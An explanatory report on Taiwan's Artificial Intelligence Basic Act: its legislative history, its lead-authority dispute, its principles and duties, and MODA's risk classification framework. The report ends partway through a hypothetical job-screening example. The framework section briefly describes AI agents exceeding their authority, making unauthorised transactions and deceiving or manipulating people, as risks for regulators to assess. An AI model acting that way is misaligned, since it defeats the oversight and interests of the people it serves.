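# Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, from the 2024 draft to passage

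## How the bill became law and which agency was put in charge

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which some official English pages call the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act, sets out in 20 articles how the government should promote AI and manage its risks. The legislature passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, the day President Lai Ching-te promulgated it. It is Taiwan's first general statute on AI. Almost all of its provisions are instructions to ministries and agencies, and very little in it directly binds companies that build or sell AI systems.

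In Taiwan, a basic act sets principles and tasks for government in one field and leaves the detailed rules to other laws. The legal scholar 章 (2026) writes in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* that the basic act sets the policy and implementing laws have to carry it out. On this reading, a basic act does not outrank ordinary statutes, and where a more specific law covers the same matter, the specific law prevails.

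Article 3 of 總統府's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), the official text from the Presidential Office, defines AI broadly as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to turn input or sensing into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's goals may be explicit or implicit. The wording is almost unchanged from the government's first draft. In a client alert, *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), the law firm K&L Gates found the definition mostly in line with those used by the European Union, the United States and the OECD.

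The Executive Yuan is Taiwan's cabinet, headed by Premier Cho Jung-tai. The Legislative Yuan is the parliament, which passes a bill at its third reading. Two cabinet-level bodies handled the AI bill in turn. The first was the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the science agency. The second was the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which makes policy on telecommunications, information systems, cybersecurity and the internet. The sector authorities are the ministries and commissions that already regulate a given field, such as the Financial Supervisory Commission for banks or the Ministry of Health and Welfare for hospitals.

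The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency and the cabinet, but two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), together had a majority of the seats in parliament. They used that majority to add provisions to the bill that the cabinet did not want.

### The early bills and the 2024 draft

Legislators proposed AI bills before the government did, but these early bills did not pass. The first that 章 found dates from May 2019, when the legislator Hsu Yu-jen and 20 colleagues proposed a basic act on AI development. The TPP caucus proposed its own bill in September 2022. That December, the legislature's education and culture committee held a public hearing whose title listed AI alongside virtual currency, the metaverse, financial technology and the prevention of fraud on campus, which suggests that AI was not yet a high priority.

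The cabinet began with administrative measures. In April 2023 it set up a coordination meeting on digital policy and law, in which ministers without portfolio steer the ministries' work on adapting legislation. This meeting was later used as an argument against part of the Act. The cabinet also issued guidelines that year for civil servants who use generative AI. The premier recounted these steps in a speech reported by the broadcaster SET (三立新聞網, *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」*, 2026).

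The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) started drafting the bill in 2024. It consulted industry, academics and other agencies, and on 15 July it published a draft, which had 18 articles according to *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm TIPLO. A 60-day public consultation followed and closed on 13 September.

This draft already contained much of the eventual Act, including the seven principles, the subsidies and tax breaks, a "sandbox" in which firms could try out AI under relaxed rules, and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It also gave MODA the task of promoting a risk classification framework. The draft was vague about who would be in charge, and K&L Gates could not tell whether the government meant to create a new agency or designate an existing one. In the meantime, the sector authorities would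 interpret and apply the provisions together with the NSTC.

### From the NSTC to MODA

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024. On 26 February 2025, the cabinet transferred the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). According to 章, it did so because the use of AI affects national security and people's rights, and because MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. The order put MODA in charge of steering the bill into law and interpreting its articles afterwards.

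For the next half-year, the legislature worked on its own proposals. It began hearings and review meetings in April 2025, before the cabinet had submitted a bill. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, ministry officials called on legislators to discuss their proposals. Chuang and Kuo report as many as 14 rival versions in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, an article for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

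The cabinet approved its own bill on 28 August 2025 and sent it to the legislature. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) describes the bill as a slightly revised version of the 2024 draft and highlights three changes.

- The cabinet ruled out a new agency. MODA would coordinate with the other ministries on the detailed rules.
- The bill went further on harmful uses of AI. As K&L Gates read it, MODA now had to issue rules to restrict or prohibit them, where the earlier text had relied on governance and prevention. National security joined the list of protected interests.
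- Research kept its exemption from the rules on liability, with a limit. A developer who tests a system in a real environment, or uses the results of research to offer a product or service, loses the exemption. The government's task of arranging compensation or insurance now concerned high-risk applications.

The third change remains in Article 17 of the Act. The second remains in altered form in Article 16, which leaves restrictions and bans to the sector authorities.

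In October MODA reported to the legislature's transport committee on the state of the bill. It promised to negotiate with all the party caucuses in keeping with a basic act's role as a framework law (數位發展部, 2025). This may have been an indirect request to add as little as possible to the bill.

### The dispute over the lead authority

Taiwanese statutes usually name a "central competent authority", the agency responsible for the law at the national level. The main institutional dispute over the bill was whether it should name one and, if so, which agency.

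| Version | Lead authority |
|---|---|
| 2024 draft | Left open; sector authorities would interpret the text with the NSTC for the time being |
| Cabinet bill, August 2025 | None in the text; MODA in charge of the bill by cabinet order |
| Six rival bills by legislators | NSTC |
| The Act | NSTC nationally; city and county governments locally |

The cabinet did not name a lead authority in its bill because, as 章 explains, basic acts generally don't name one. K&L Gates describes MODA as the coordinator, which is consistent with this because the cabinet had given MODA that role, and a later cabinet could have moved the role again.

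Six of the rival bills would have specified the lead agency in law. Their lead sponsors were Ko Ju-chun, Hsieh Yi-fong, Lin Szu-ming, Chiu Jo-hua, Wan Mei-ling and Hsu Yu-chen, all of the KMT. Ko's bill had 37 signatories, and TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025) credits Ko with leading the effort. Ko argued publicly that industry faced systemic problems and that the legal framework had to come faster. That is a reason to want a law, but it does not explain why the NSTC should lead rather than MODA, which had taken over the bill only that February.

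DPP legislators objected that basic laws traditionally do not specify an authority. That alone is a weak argument, since parliament can depart from a drafting habit. Chuang and Kuo list more practical worries: an early choice might limit the government's flexibility later, agencies' tasks might overlap, the line between a basic act and the implementing laws might blur, and nobody had carried out a regulatory impact assessment. MODA and the NSTC, one of which the opposition wanted to put in charge, both told the committee that certain provisions were inadvisable.

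One argument for naming a central lead authority in the Act is that Article 18 requires sector authorities to consult one. The government has two years to revise its rules, and where existing law has gaps during that period, the sector authority concerned must consult the central lead authority and then interpret the Act. The cabinet had meant MODA to do the interpreting, but an order giving it that role is easier to reverse than a statute and would have made it harder for outsiders to find out whom to hold responsible.

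Opposition legislators preserved the disputed clauses in committee for negotiation before the plenary session, where their majority protected them. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), a report by the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, the KMT and the TPP passed the NSTC clause over DPP objections on 23 December. Neither that report nor the accounts by MODA and by Chuang and Kuo give a tally, so it is unclear whether there was a recorded vote on the clause. Under Article 20, the law took effect on promulgation three weeks later, not immediately as TVBS News reported.

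Ko's and Hsu Yu-chen's rival bills also supplied a clause in Article 11 that favours new technology when laws conflict, and 章 traces the incentives in Article 10 to a TPP proposal. Wan wanted the protection of intellectual property to be a separate principle. Ko and others took up the idea in an amendment, but the Act does not include it.

### No penalties

Legislators also argued over whether a basic act should punish AI developers or users. None of the Act's 20 articles sets a fine or any other sanction.

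The Basic Act comes closest to enforcement in Articles 5 and 16. Article 5 lists harms that the government should keep AI from causing, including injury to life or property, threats to national security, discrimination and false advertising. Article 16 requires sector authorities to restrict or prohibit uses that cause these harms, in accordance with the law, but the power to do so, and any fine, must come from another statute. For example, a developer who trains a model on other people's works without permission may be liable under the Copyright Act, but the Basic Act adds no penalty.

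For this reason 章 classes the Act as soft law, the approach of Japan, Britain and Singapore, and contrasts it with the European Union's and South Korea's AI laws, which carry penalties. 章 considers the missing penalties a less serious flaw than the Act's failure to spell out what basic rights people have when AI is developed and used, and says the Act offers mostly declarations of policy. That criticism is hard to dismiss. A law addressed to government normally has no fines, and later statutes can add them, but one would expect a basic act to set out the rights that those statutes should protect.

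### Who does what

Article 2 makes the NSTC the lead authority at national level and gives city and county governments the same role locally. Its second paragraph limits these roles considerably, because any matter within a sector authority's remit stays with that authority. Copyright questions about AI, for instance, remain with the Ministry of Economic Affairs and its intellectual property office.

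MODA lost the coordinator title the cabinet had intended for it but kept the work on risk. Under Article 16, it promotes the risk classification framework and helps sector authorities write their own rules based on it.

A hospital regulator therefore deals with two agencies. It works with MODA on the risk framework. If it finds a gap in existing law and wants to know how the Act applies, it must go to the NSTC under Article 18. Both questions will often come up in the same case, because how to treat a risky medical system can easily depend on what the Act means. Chuang and Kuo raised this difficulty as soon as the bill passed, asking how the NSTC would carry out its new responsibilities and which of the two agencies should manage the subordinate regulations.

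The Ministry of Health and Welfare issued guidelines on generative AI in medical institutions on 29 May 2026, and MODA published its framework on 7 July. *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026), an article sponsored by the author's law firm, Lee and Li, gives both dates. The NSTC drafted the national strategy. So far each agency has kept largely to work it was already equipped to do. A disagreement between MODA and the NSTC over a particular use of AI would be harder to handle, because the Act has no procedure for that short of taking it to the premier.

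### The strategy committee

The opposition also added the National AI Strategy Special Committee, which Article 6 requires the cabinet to set up. The idea came from Ko's and Hsu Yu-chen's bills. The premier convenes the committee. Its members are scholars and experts, representatives of industry and AI-related civic groups, ministers without portfolio, agency heads, and the heads of city and county governments. They coordinate, promote and supervise AI affairs nationwide and adopt a national AI development guideline, the government's overall strategy. The committee must meet at least once a year and whenever an emergency or major incident occurs. The NSTC does the staff work.

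The cabinet had reservations from the start. In a written report to a joint committee session on 14 May 2025, it argued that existing arrangements between ministries could deal with a major AI incident and that the 2023 coordination meeting could also handle such matters. That meeting already had four working groups, on AI law, personal data protection, data innovation and digital services. After the Act passed, critics cited by Chuang and Kuo made the same point and warned of duplication and bureaucratic inefficiency. 章 expects the new committee to take over some of the older meeting's functions, which would reduce the overlap but not entirely remove it.

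Accounts differ on when the committee was created. Tseng dates it to March 2026. However, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports that on 21 May the premier was still speaking of a committee that the cabinet would establish, and Chung's *Taipei Times* report, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (2026), treats that day as the announcement. The cabinet may have formally created the committee in March and appointed its members later. Cho did not give the members their letters of appointment until the first meeting, on 23 June.

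That meeting adopted the NSTC's draft development guideline in principle. Its central idea is "sovereign AI", which the Central News Agency (中央社) report *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026) describes as a safe and trustworthy AI ecosystem built on Taiwan's own data and liberal democratic values. Education, healthcare, finance and justice are to be the demonstration fields. Cho told the ministries to align their spending plans with the strategy and to work through an existing investment programme, the AI New Ten Major Constructions, on which the cabinet expects to spend more than NT$130 billion over four years.

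Tseng argues for the committee on the grounds that the NSTC, MODA and other agencies each pursued AI policy under separate mandates before 2026, while a body under the premier can set priorities for computing power, data, industry, talent and legal reform together and direct resources to match. Tseng fairly describes what Taiwan needed, but it is less clear that this required a new committee, since the premier already had authority over all these agencies. Cho set the working deadlines for carrying out the Act, including risk assessments by July 2026 and sector rules by January 2028, at an ordinary weekly cabinet meeting a month before the committee first met. The committee has to meet only once a year, so it will not do much of the daily coordinating.

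The committee does add a strategy that the government is legally bound to produce, and seats for people who are not part of cabinet meetings. Cho stressed the role of local governments, telling the first meeting that AI policy could not stay with the central government alone. 陳 (2026), in *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, reported that two of the most prominent local leaders on the committee, Chiang Wan-an and Lu Shiow-yen, the KMT mayors of Taipei and Taichung, were absent.

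## The seven principles and the duties on innovation, data and labour

The Act's duties concern only systems that meet the definition in Article 3, which requires autonomous operation and the use of machine learning. Tseng and Huang explain in *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* that the drafters wanted to separate AI from other software. The mention of machine learning is probably the main way the definition does this. A chatbot or a credit-scoring model clearly qualifies, but a benefits calculator that follows fixed rules probably does not, even if it decides how much money someone gets.

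Article 4 of 總統府's official text states what each of the seven principles requires.

| Principle | What Article 4 requires |
|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Take account of social fairness and the environment; provide education and training so that people can adapt to AI and the digital divide narrows |
| Human autonomy | Support human autonomy; respect basic rights and cultural values; allow human oversight; respect the rule of law and democracy |
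| Privacy protection and data governance | Protect personal data and trade secrets, prevent leaks and keep data use to a minimum; open non-sensitive data for reuse, within the constitutional right to privacy |
| Cyber security and safety | Set up defences against threats and attacks so that systems are robust and secure |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose or label AI output appropriately, so that people can judge the risks and see how it affects their interests |
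| Fairness and non-discrimination | Avoid algorithmic bias as far as possible; do not discriminate against particular groups |
| Accountability | Make sure that those involved take responsibility, both within their organisations and towards society |

The cabinet's explanatory notes, which 章 quotes, are more specific in places. The rights under human autonomy include control over one's name, likeness and voice. Accountability means developers, deployers and end users each carry a share of responsibility. For transparency, according to the notes, developers should weigh the accuracy of a system's decisions against how well the people affected can understand them. The Act does not rank the principles, so an agency that finds two of them in conflict has to decide which takes priority.

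All seven principles, including transparency, apply to the government when it promotes AI research and use, so no company breaks the Act by leaving its chatbot's output unlabelled. The Taiwan chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), by lawyers at Lee and Li, reports no enforcement action under the Act as of May 2026.

### How the principles can reach firms

The principles affect companies mainly through Article 18, which requires government bodies to review the laws and administrative measures they are responsible for. If these conflict with the Act, or if no rule covers a matter, the body must write, amend or repeal rules within two years of the Act taking effect, by January 2028. The 2024 draft also called for a review, but Tseng and Huang's summary of it includes no deadline.

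Tseng regards the seven principles as the benchmark for this review. The Central News Agency (中央社) reported in July 2026 that ministries are also supposed to use MODA's risk classification framework when they re-examine their rules. Legislators can hold ministers to the deadline, but the Act sets no consequence for missing it.

章 points out that agencies can issue regulations and internal administrative rules within their powers, but neither may contradict or go beyond a statute. If no existing law lets a ministry impose a new duty on companies, it must therefore draft a bill and get the legislature to pass it.

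Until the rules are in place, sector authorities may interpret the Act with the NSTC, but only to address matters that existing law does not cover. Suppose the rules on medical records did not cover software that drafts them automatically. The health ministry could then apply the principles on human oversight and privacy when deciding how hospitals should treat the drafts. It could not use the principles to override an existing rule.

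So far, regulators have mostly produced guidance. In May 2026 the health ministry issued guidelines for hospitals and other medical institutions that use generative AI or are preparing to. According to Tseng, they cover responsibility within the institution, risk management, patient safety, data protection, documentation, and openness with patients. Tseng describes them as the current baseline expectation and thinks the ministry will build on them if it regulates further. In June the National Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, advised broadcasters to clearly and consistently disclose AI-generated content in news reporting. It issued the advice in line with the Act, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026).

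The most developed guidance comes from the Financial Supervisory Commission and is older than the Act. The commission published principles on AI in October 2023 and guidelines in June 2024. Chambers classes the guidelines as administrative guidance. The commission encourages industry associations to work them into their own codes and advises financial institutions without such a code to follow the guidelines directly.

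A bank would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines. Tseng calls them a de facto standard of care and expects the commission to refer to them in supervisory reviews, audits and licensing decisions. This pressure depends on powers the regulator already has. A software company that needs no licence and has no regulator of its own has much less reason to follow a guideline. As before, it must obey ordinary law, such as the statutes on copyright, personal data and consumer protection.

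### Money and test environments

Article 9 requires the government to budget generously for AI and to keep funding in line with its policy needs, "within its fiscal capacity". It does not specify an amount or a share of the budget, so almost any figure would comply.

Article 10 lists the ways to spend the money: subsidies, commissioned work, investment, awards, advice, and tax or financial incentives. It also requires annual reports. The government must regularly publish results and evaluations and use them to decide whether to continue a policy or move resources elsewhere. These reporting and evaluation duties may prove more useful than the list of spending methods, although the Act does not require the evaluator to be independent of the agency that spent the money.

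Much of this support began before the Act. MODA's *業務概況報告* (2026), an April report to the legislature, describes a NT$10 billion programme for investing in AI start-ups and other digital firms, which the government approved in August 2024. The programme opened for applications in March 2025 and had approved six investments, worth about NT$76 million in all, by the end of February 2026. At that rate, it would invest only about a twentieth of the money in its seven-year investment period.

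MODA has also had AI computing centres added to the types of major public infrastructure for which private investors receive tax breaks. The finance ministry announced the change on 30 March 2026, and in April MODA invited companies to propose centres that they would build, own and operate. Three companies applied and two passed the qualification review, according to 數位發展部's *第26次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a July meeting of MODA's department heads.

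MODA's Administration for Digital Industries has asked for more than NT$6.5 billion for 2027, about NT$1.2 billion more than the year before, according to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, since the agency also supports independent game studios.

The second paragraph of Article 11 allows sector authorities to set up test environments, usually called sandboxes, for innovative AI products and services, or to improve existing ones. Taiwan has had two sandbox laws since 2018, one for financial technology and one for unmanned vehicles, including aircraft and ships. Under these laws, according to Chambers, a company applies for approval and can be exempt from certain licensing requirements and legal liabilities during the experiment. Afterwards the authority examines the results and, if they are good, reviews and amends the rules to legalise the activity. The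 company may still need a licence to offer the service outside the sandbox.

Those exemptions come from specific statutes. Article 11 grants none, and its use of "may" leaves the decision to each authority. A health or education ministry that wanted to suspend a statutory requirement for an AI trial would probably need its own sandbox law. Without one, it could still offer advice, test sites and data, which might be enough for many products.

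### Data

Under Article 13, the government must create mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data, and regularly review the related rules. It must also improve the quality and quantity of the data that AI in Taiwan uses, so that training and output reflect the country's cultural diversity and protect intellectual property. The 2024 draft mentioned only training results.

The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates agencies and officials, had found serious problems here before the Act passed. Its investigation report (調查報告), which follows events up to February 2025, examined TAIDE, a language model that the NSTC launched in April 2023 for users of traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The TAIDE team had only 58 training datasets from the public sector. Just two of them, a finance ministry dictionary and tourist information about Tainan, were available in full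 on the government's open-data platform, which listed more than 50,000 datasets.

One reason was that agencies had mostly published statistics and lists, while training a language model requires running text. MODA offered the team about 1,692 datasets in 2023. The team used none of them, and MODA did not know what had happened to them.

Copyright was another obstacle. Outside contractors produced much of the material on government websites, and some contracts allowed the agency only to display it. Of the 186 agency websites MODA checked, four had waived copyright so that anyone could copy the content. The team therefore had to ask agencies one by one. The Control Yuan noted with some irritation that the Central News Agency wanted payment for its data, while ETtoday, a private news site, offered its own for free.

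The Control Yuan faulted MODA for neglecting the problem and the cabinet for failing to coordinate. MODA replied that its platform served general needs and did not collect data for particular projects. That was a fair description, but it meant nobody was responsible for collecting the data needed for a language model.

On 24 December 2025, the day after the Act passed, MODA opened a training corpus for AI developers. By April 2026 it held more than 3,000 datasets with over 1.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to MODA's report. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the corpus is more useful for adapting an existing model to Taiwan than for building one from scratch. MODA also wrote a standard licence for the corpus. In July it added about 20 million tokens on Hakka language and culture, the financial news site 鉅亨網 reported.

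MODA wants to strengthen the legal basis for data sharing with a separate data-innovation bill. MODA's *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization Released* outlines the version that went out for comment in June 2025. Agencies would publish open data under standard licences and generally share data without granting exclusive rights. They would appoint chief data officers, and the cabinet would have an advisory council on data. The bill would also encourage companies to share data and offer them incentives to do so.

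The bill is still a draft. MODA's April report says it went to the cabinet on 31 October 2025, while MODA's *Data Innovation & Utilization Act (Draft)*, a progress page, gives March 2026. The dates may differ because the ministry submitted a revised version. Its legal department was still working on the bill in July, and 林 (2026), in *數發部研議AI資料使用報酬，費率與分配方式待訂*, described it as a draft in late October.

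Even if the bill passes, agencies may be slow to release data. A MODA official told the Control Yuan that the law would protect civil servants from liability but would contain no penalties, because its purpose was promotion. The Control Yuan concluded that the bill lacked an effective tool for getting agencies to release data and that the cabinet would have to press them.

Article 14 requires sector authorities, in consultation with the data protection authority, to prevent the unnecessary collection, processing or use of personal data when people develop or use AI. They must also promote data protection by design, which means developers build protection into a system from the start, and by default, which means the protective settings apply unless someone changes them. Like the principles, these duties fall on the authorities, and a developer's own obligations still come from data protection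 law.

Collecting as little personal data as possible conflicts somewhat with giving AI developers more data. MODA is working on technical ways to ease this conflict, such as synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. It has tested privacy tools of this kind with the interior ministry's statistics department and with financial institutions.

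### Copyright

The Act names intellectual property only in Article 13 and does not settle whether AI developers may train on other people's works without permission. In a June 2023 letter, the intellectual property office took the view that training a model involves copying, so the developer needs the owner's consent unless an exception in the Copyright Act applies, which a court must decide case by case.

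Article 11 requires the government to provide "fair use" when AI is developed, trained and tested. Fair use normally means using a protected work lawfully without the owner's permission. 章 objects that ministries have no power to provide it. The legislature can write exceptions into the Copyright Act, and courts can judge individual cases by the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone took and the effect on its market. A ministry can only propose an amendment. This objection seems right, so a developer should not treat Article 11 as permission to copy. The article also favours new technology when laws conflict, but 章 does not think this preference can override copyright law.

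章 also worries that agencies could open works whose copyright belongs to someone else, because the draft data-innovation bill defines government data to include material that agencies have obtained as well as material they have produced. 章 reads Article 13 as allowing the government to open its own data but only to encourage private owners to open theirs. If the government wants more private works in training data, 章 suggests using the Act's funding provisions to subsidise licence fees.

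MODA began in September 2026 by inviting authors and publishers to donate works to the corpus, with a right to withdraw them. The minister donated two of his books. A month later MODA met the culture ministry, the intellectual property office and representatives of both industries, and proposed a system in which AI companies would pay for data. 林 reports that MODA announced no rates, no way of dividing the money and no starting date.

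The intellectual property office is drafting guidelines on generative AI and copyright. At a hearing in July, its deputy head described them as administrative guidance and said courts would still decide whether a particular use infringes copyright. The guidelines may help developers estimate their risk, but they cannot give developers a right to train on a work.

### Labour

Article 15 has three short paragraphs.

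The first paragraph requires the government to actively use AI to secure workers' labour rights. Read literally, this is about AI as a tool, which a labour inspectorate might use to find unpaid overtime in payroll records. The paragraph does not mention protecting workers from AI that their employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss them.

The second paragraph requires the government to close the skill gaps that AI creates, raise participation in the labour market, protect economic security and put decent work into practice. The third requires it to help people who lose their jobs because of AI to find work that suits their abilities.

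Tseng and Huang's summary of the 2024 draft included skill gaps, labour rights and help for the unemployed. The Act also lists broader aims that are not in that summary: labour market participation, economic security and decent work. It sets no benefit, budget or target for them. Nor does it explain how to establish that AI caused a job loss. This could matter a great deal, because a company rarely cuts staff for only one reason, and a worker who was never hired cannot cite a dismissal as evidence.

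Article 15 places no duties on employers. It does not require them to warn staff before introducing AI, consult them, retrain them or help pay for support for those they dismiss. Existing labour law still applies, since Article 1 refers to other laws for whatever the Act does not cover.

The labour ministry may fill part of this gap. Tseng reported in mid-2026 that it was preparing guidance for employers that use AI in personnel decisions, performance assessment and workplace monitoring. According to Chambers, the labour, finance, health and education regulators were also the first four in talks with MODA about using a checklist to assess AI risks in their fields. Both steps concern people in work, and the ministry would still have to say who qualifies for help after losing a job and what they get.

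Training is further along, though it mostly serves other people. MODA says its programmes trained 5,253 people in AI in 2025. They were developers, specialists who adapt AI for businesses, and about 1,000 high-school students.

### The government's own use of AI

Article 19 applies to agencies without any further law. An agency that uses AI to do its work or provide a service must assess the risks, plan how to respond to them, and adopt rules of use or internal controls that suit the work. These duties cover every use of AI, including those that no sector authority has classed as high-risk. However, the agency does not have to publish its assessment or tell the people affected that it used AI.

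Some of these uses are sensitive. Chambers mentions systems that look for tax evasion, help run a detention centre and show judges sentencing trends in similar cases. In 2019 the Railway Bureau tested video surveillance with facial recognition. The trial immediately raised privacy concerns and legal doubts, and the authorities later said they were reluctant to use the function again. A risk assessment should catch such problems before a trial begins.

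Agencies are also under pressure to use more AI. The government's personnel agency made AI adoption a focus of its 2026 staffing appraisals, which cover 32 ministries and other bodies directly under the cabinet, according to 數位發展部. In June the government published guidelines for recognising civil servants' AI skills, which agencies are trying out for six months. Use of the shared AI platform still seems very low for a whole central government. A MODA official told legislators in November that central ministries used about 100 million tokens on it a year, 報新聞 reported. Ministries may also use other tools.

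MODA has written a reference handbook on AI in the public sector to help agencies with the assessments. The handbook covers impact assessments, internal controls and documentation. MODA tried out a draft for a year and issued the final version in early 2026, along with an online version that uses AI to answer questions. Tseng expects the handbook to have influence beyond government, because standards for public agencies often become part of procurement requirements and audits. A company that sells AI to a ministry may have to meet those standards as a condition of the contract, even though the Act imposes no duties on the company.

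## How AI risks are classified and what a high-risk finding triggers

The Act deals with risk in three linked articles. Article 5 covers the harms that the government should prevent, Article 16 covers MODA's framework and the sector rules based on it, and Article 17 covers liability for high-risk applications.

The harms listed in Article 5 of the Presidential Office's official text include injury, threats to national security, damage to social order or the environment, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation and fabrication. The list ends by referring to breaches of relevant regulations, so an AI-written falsehood probably counts only if it breaks an existing rule.

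The same article requires clear precautions or warnings on any AI product or system that a sector authority, after consulting MODA, finds to be a high-risk application. The sentence begins with the best interests of children, so the scope of the duty is unclear. In its assessment of AI's impact on children, MODA described the duty as covering higher-risk AI in situations that involve children. The framework it published four months later applies the duty to every high-risk application, which fits the article's wording better.

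Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is liable for a high-risk application and on what conditions, and to set up a remedy, compensation or insurance scheme. The "or" suggests that one of the three is enough. The article also contains the limited exemption for research. A team testing a diagnostic model on old scans would keep the exemption, but would lose it if it tested the model on patients in a clinic.

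Each of these steps has a forerunner in the 2024 draft, as Tseng and Huang summarise it.

| Step | 2024 draft | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to prevent | Injury, property damage, harm to social order or the environment, conflicts of interest, bias, false advertising, misinformation | A similar list, with national security added and conflicts of interest removed |
| Tools for checking AI systems | MODA and other agencies may provide or recommend them | They must do so, after consulting industry, academics, civic groups and legal experts |
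| Warnings | Labelling is one of several possible mechanisms | Mandatory for high-risk products and systems |
| Sector rules | Sector authorities may write them from MODA's framework | They must write them as risk management requires, and restrict or ban harmful uses under the law |
| Liability and compensation | Rules for AI applications, based on their risk class | Rules for high-risk applications only |
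| Research | Exempt before application | Exempt until real-world testing or use in a product or service |

The Act therefore places firmer requirements on ministries than the draft did, but its liability provisions cover fewer applications. It also omits the draft's list of mechanisms, such as inspection, disclosure and traceability, though MODA's framework includes most of them as options.

### The risk classification framework

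The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) says it started studying a framework in 2025, when it took over the bill. It sent a draft to the cabinet in March 2026, according to its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. The Central News Agency reported that the final text took effect on 7 July, the day MODA announced it.

Government agencies must follow the framework. Tseng and Cheng note in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that it does not currently bind AI applications outside government directly. Tseng adds in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that the regulations ministries later base on it will bind developers and deployers.

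The framework sorts AI risks into three groups with 20 types in all.

| Group | Risk types |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the system's design | Security holes and attacks; lack of transparency; behaviour that departs from human intentions and social values; dangerous capabilities; privacy violations; infringement of intellectual property; unfair discrimination; false or misleading information |
| Problems in operation and use | Over-reliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; cyberattacks; AI agents that exceed their authority |
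| Effects on society and the environment | Distorted competition between companies or countries; concentration of power and benefits; greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; cognitive warfare |

"Dangerous capabilities" include deceiving or manipulating people, acquiring resources without human help and developing new abilities. The term applies whether a developer built the capability in or the system picked it up from its surroundings.

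AI agents are systems that plan, use outside tools and carry out complex tasks over time. The framework warns that an agent may depart from its instructions and access systems without authorisation, and that several agents may trigger one another in a chain reaction too fast for people to stop. One of MODA's examples is an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions.

The list MODA used at the start of 2026 had 18 types. The two additions are agents and cognitive warfare, by which MODA means the use of generated content and automated accounts to manipulate public debate, elections and policy.

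The framework excludes military AI, which remains under defence law, although the Act makes no such exception. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with one of MODA's examples of serious harm, a major defence decision system whose algorithm nobody can audit.

### The four steps

A sector authority first lists the current and upcoming AI uses in its field. For each use, it records the purpose, the technology, and the people who develop, deploy, use, or are affected by the system. It must then complete the remaining steps separately for each use.

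In the second step, the authority compares the use with the 20 risk types and takes any that apply forward to the next step. MODA will review the list regularly, and authorities are supposed to watch for risks not yet on it.

In the third step, the authority asks whether the use could seriously harm any of six interests: national security, fundamental rights, safety of life, property, social order or the environment. If so, it must classify the use as a high-risk application. The possibility of harm is enough, and the authority does not consider existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards at this stage. For example, it would assess a surgical robot without taking into account the rules that govern it or its emergency stop.

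This rule prevents a ministry from dismissing a risk because it trusts its own regulations. It could also make a great many uses high-risk, because MODA does not define "serious". MODA instead gives at least one example for each of the 20 types, ranging from someone remotely taking over life-support equipment to data centres using so much energy that they affect the national emissions target. The authority still has to judge each case. MODA tells it to consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are, and suggests consulting experts from several fields if the case is hard to decide.

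The form also allows the answer "hard to tell yet", in which case the authority monitors the use, collects data and comments from those involved, and reassesses it at the next review. This is sensible for a new technology, but it also makes it easy for a hesitant ministry to postpone a finding. The form has no field for the consultation with MODA that Article 5 requires before a high-risk finding.

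Existing safeguards finally count in the fourth step. The authority decides whether they deal with each risk fully, partly or hardly at all. Where there are gaps, it chooses measures in proportion to the risk:

- It can support the industry with training, advice for small firms and help in writing codes of conduct. It can also give firms that follow such codes priority in public procurement.
- It can require companies to supply documentation, tell users that they are dealing with AI, or label deepfakes.
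- It can make a system pass a review before launch, with an impact assessment, an audit by a recognised third party, technical records and event logs.
- It can restrict or ban the use.

The authority may combine these measures and does not have to try the mildest first. For a high-risk application, it has two duties. It must require the businesses it regulates to display warnings, and it must settle liability and set up the remedy, compensation or insurance scheme under Article 17. A high-risk finding does not automatically lead to an audit, a licence or a ban.

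### An illustration: software that screens job applicants

The following example does not describe a decision by any ministry. Suppose employers in Taiwan use a program that reads CVs, compares them with the records of past hires and gives each applicant a score. The labour ministry would be the natural authority to assess it.

1. **List the use.** The ministry records that the program ranks applicants for private employers and that it learned from past hiring decisions. The people involved are the developer, the employers, their recruiters and the applicants, including those whose CVs no recruiter ever opens.
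2. **Identify the risks.** Discrimination is the obvious one. The ministry would probably also tick lack of transparency, privacy and over-reliance, since a busy recruiter may simply accept the ranking.
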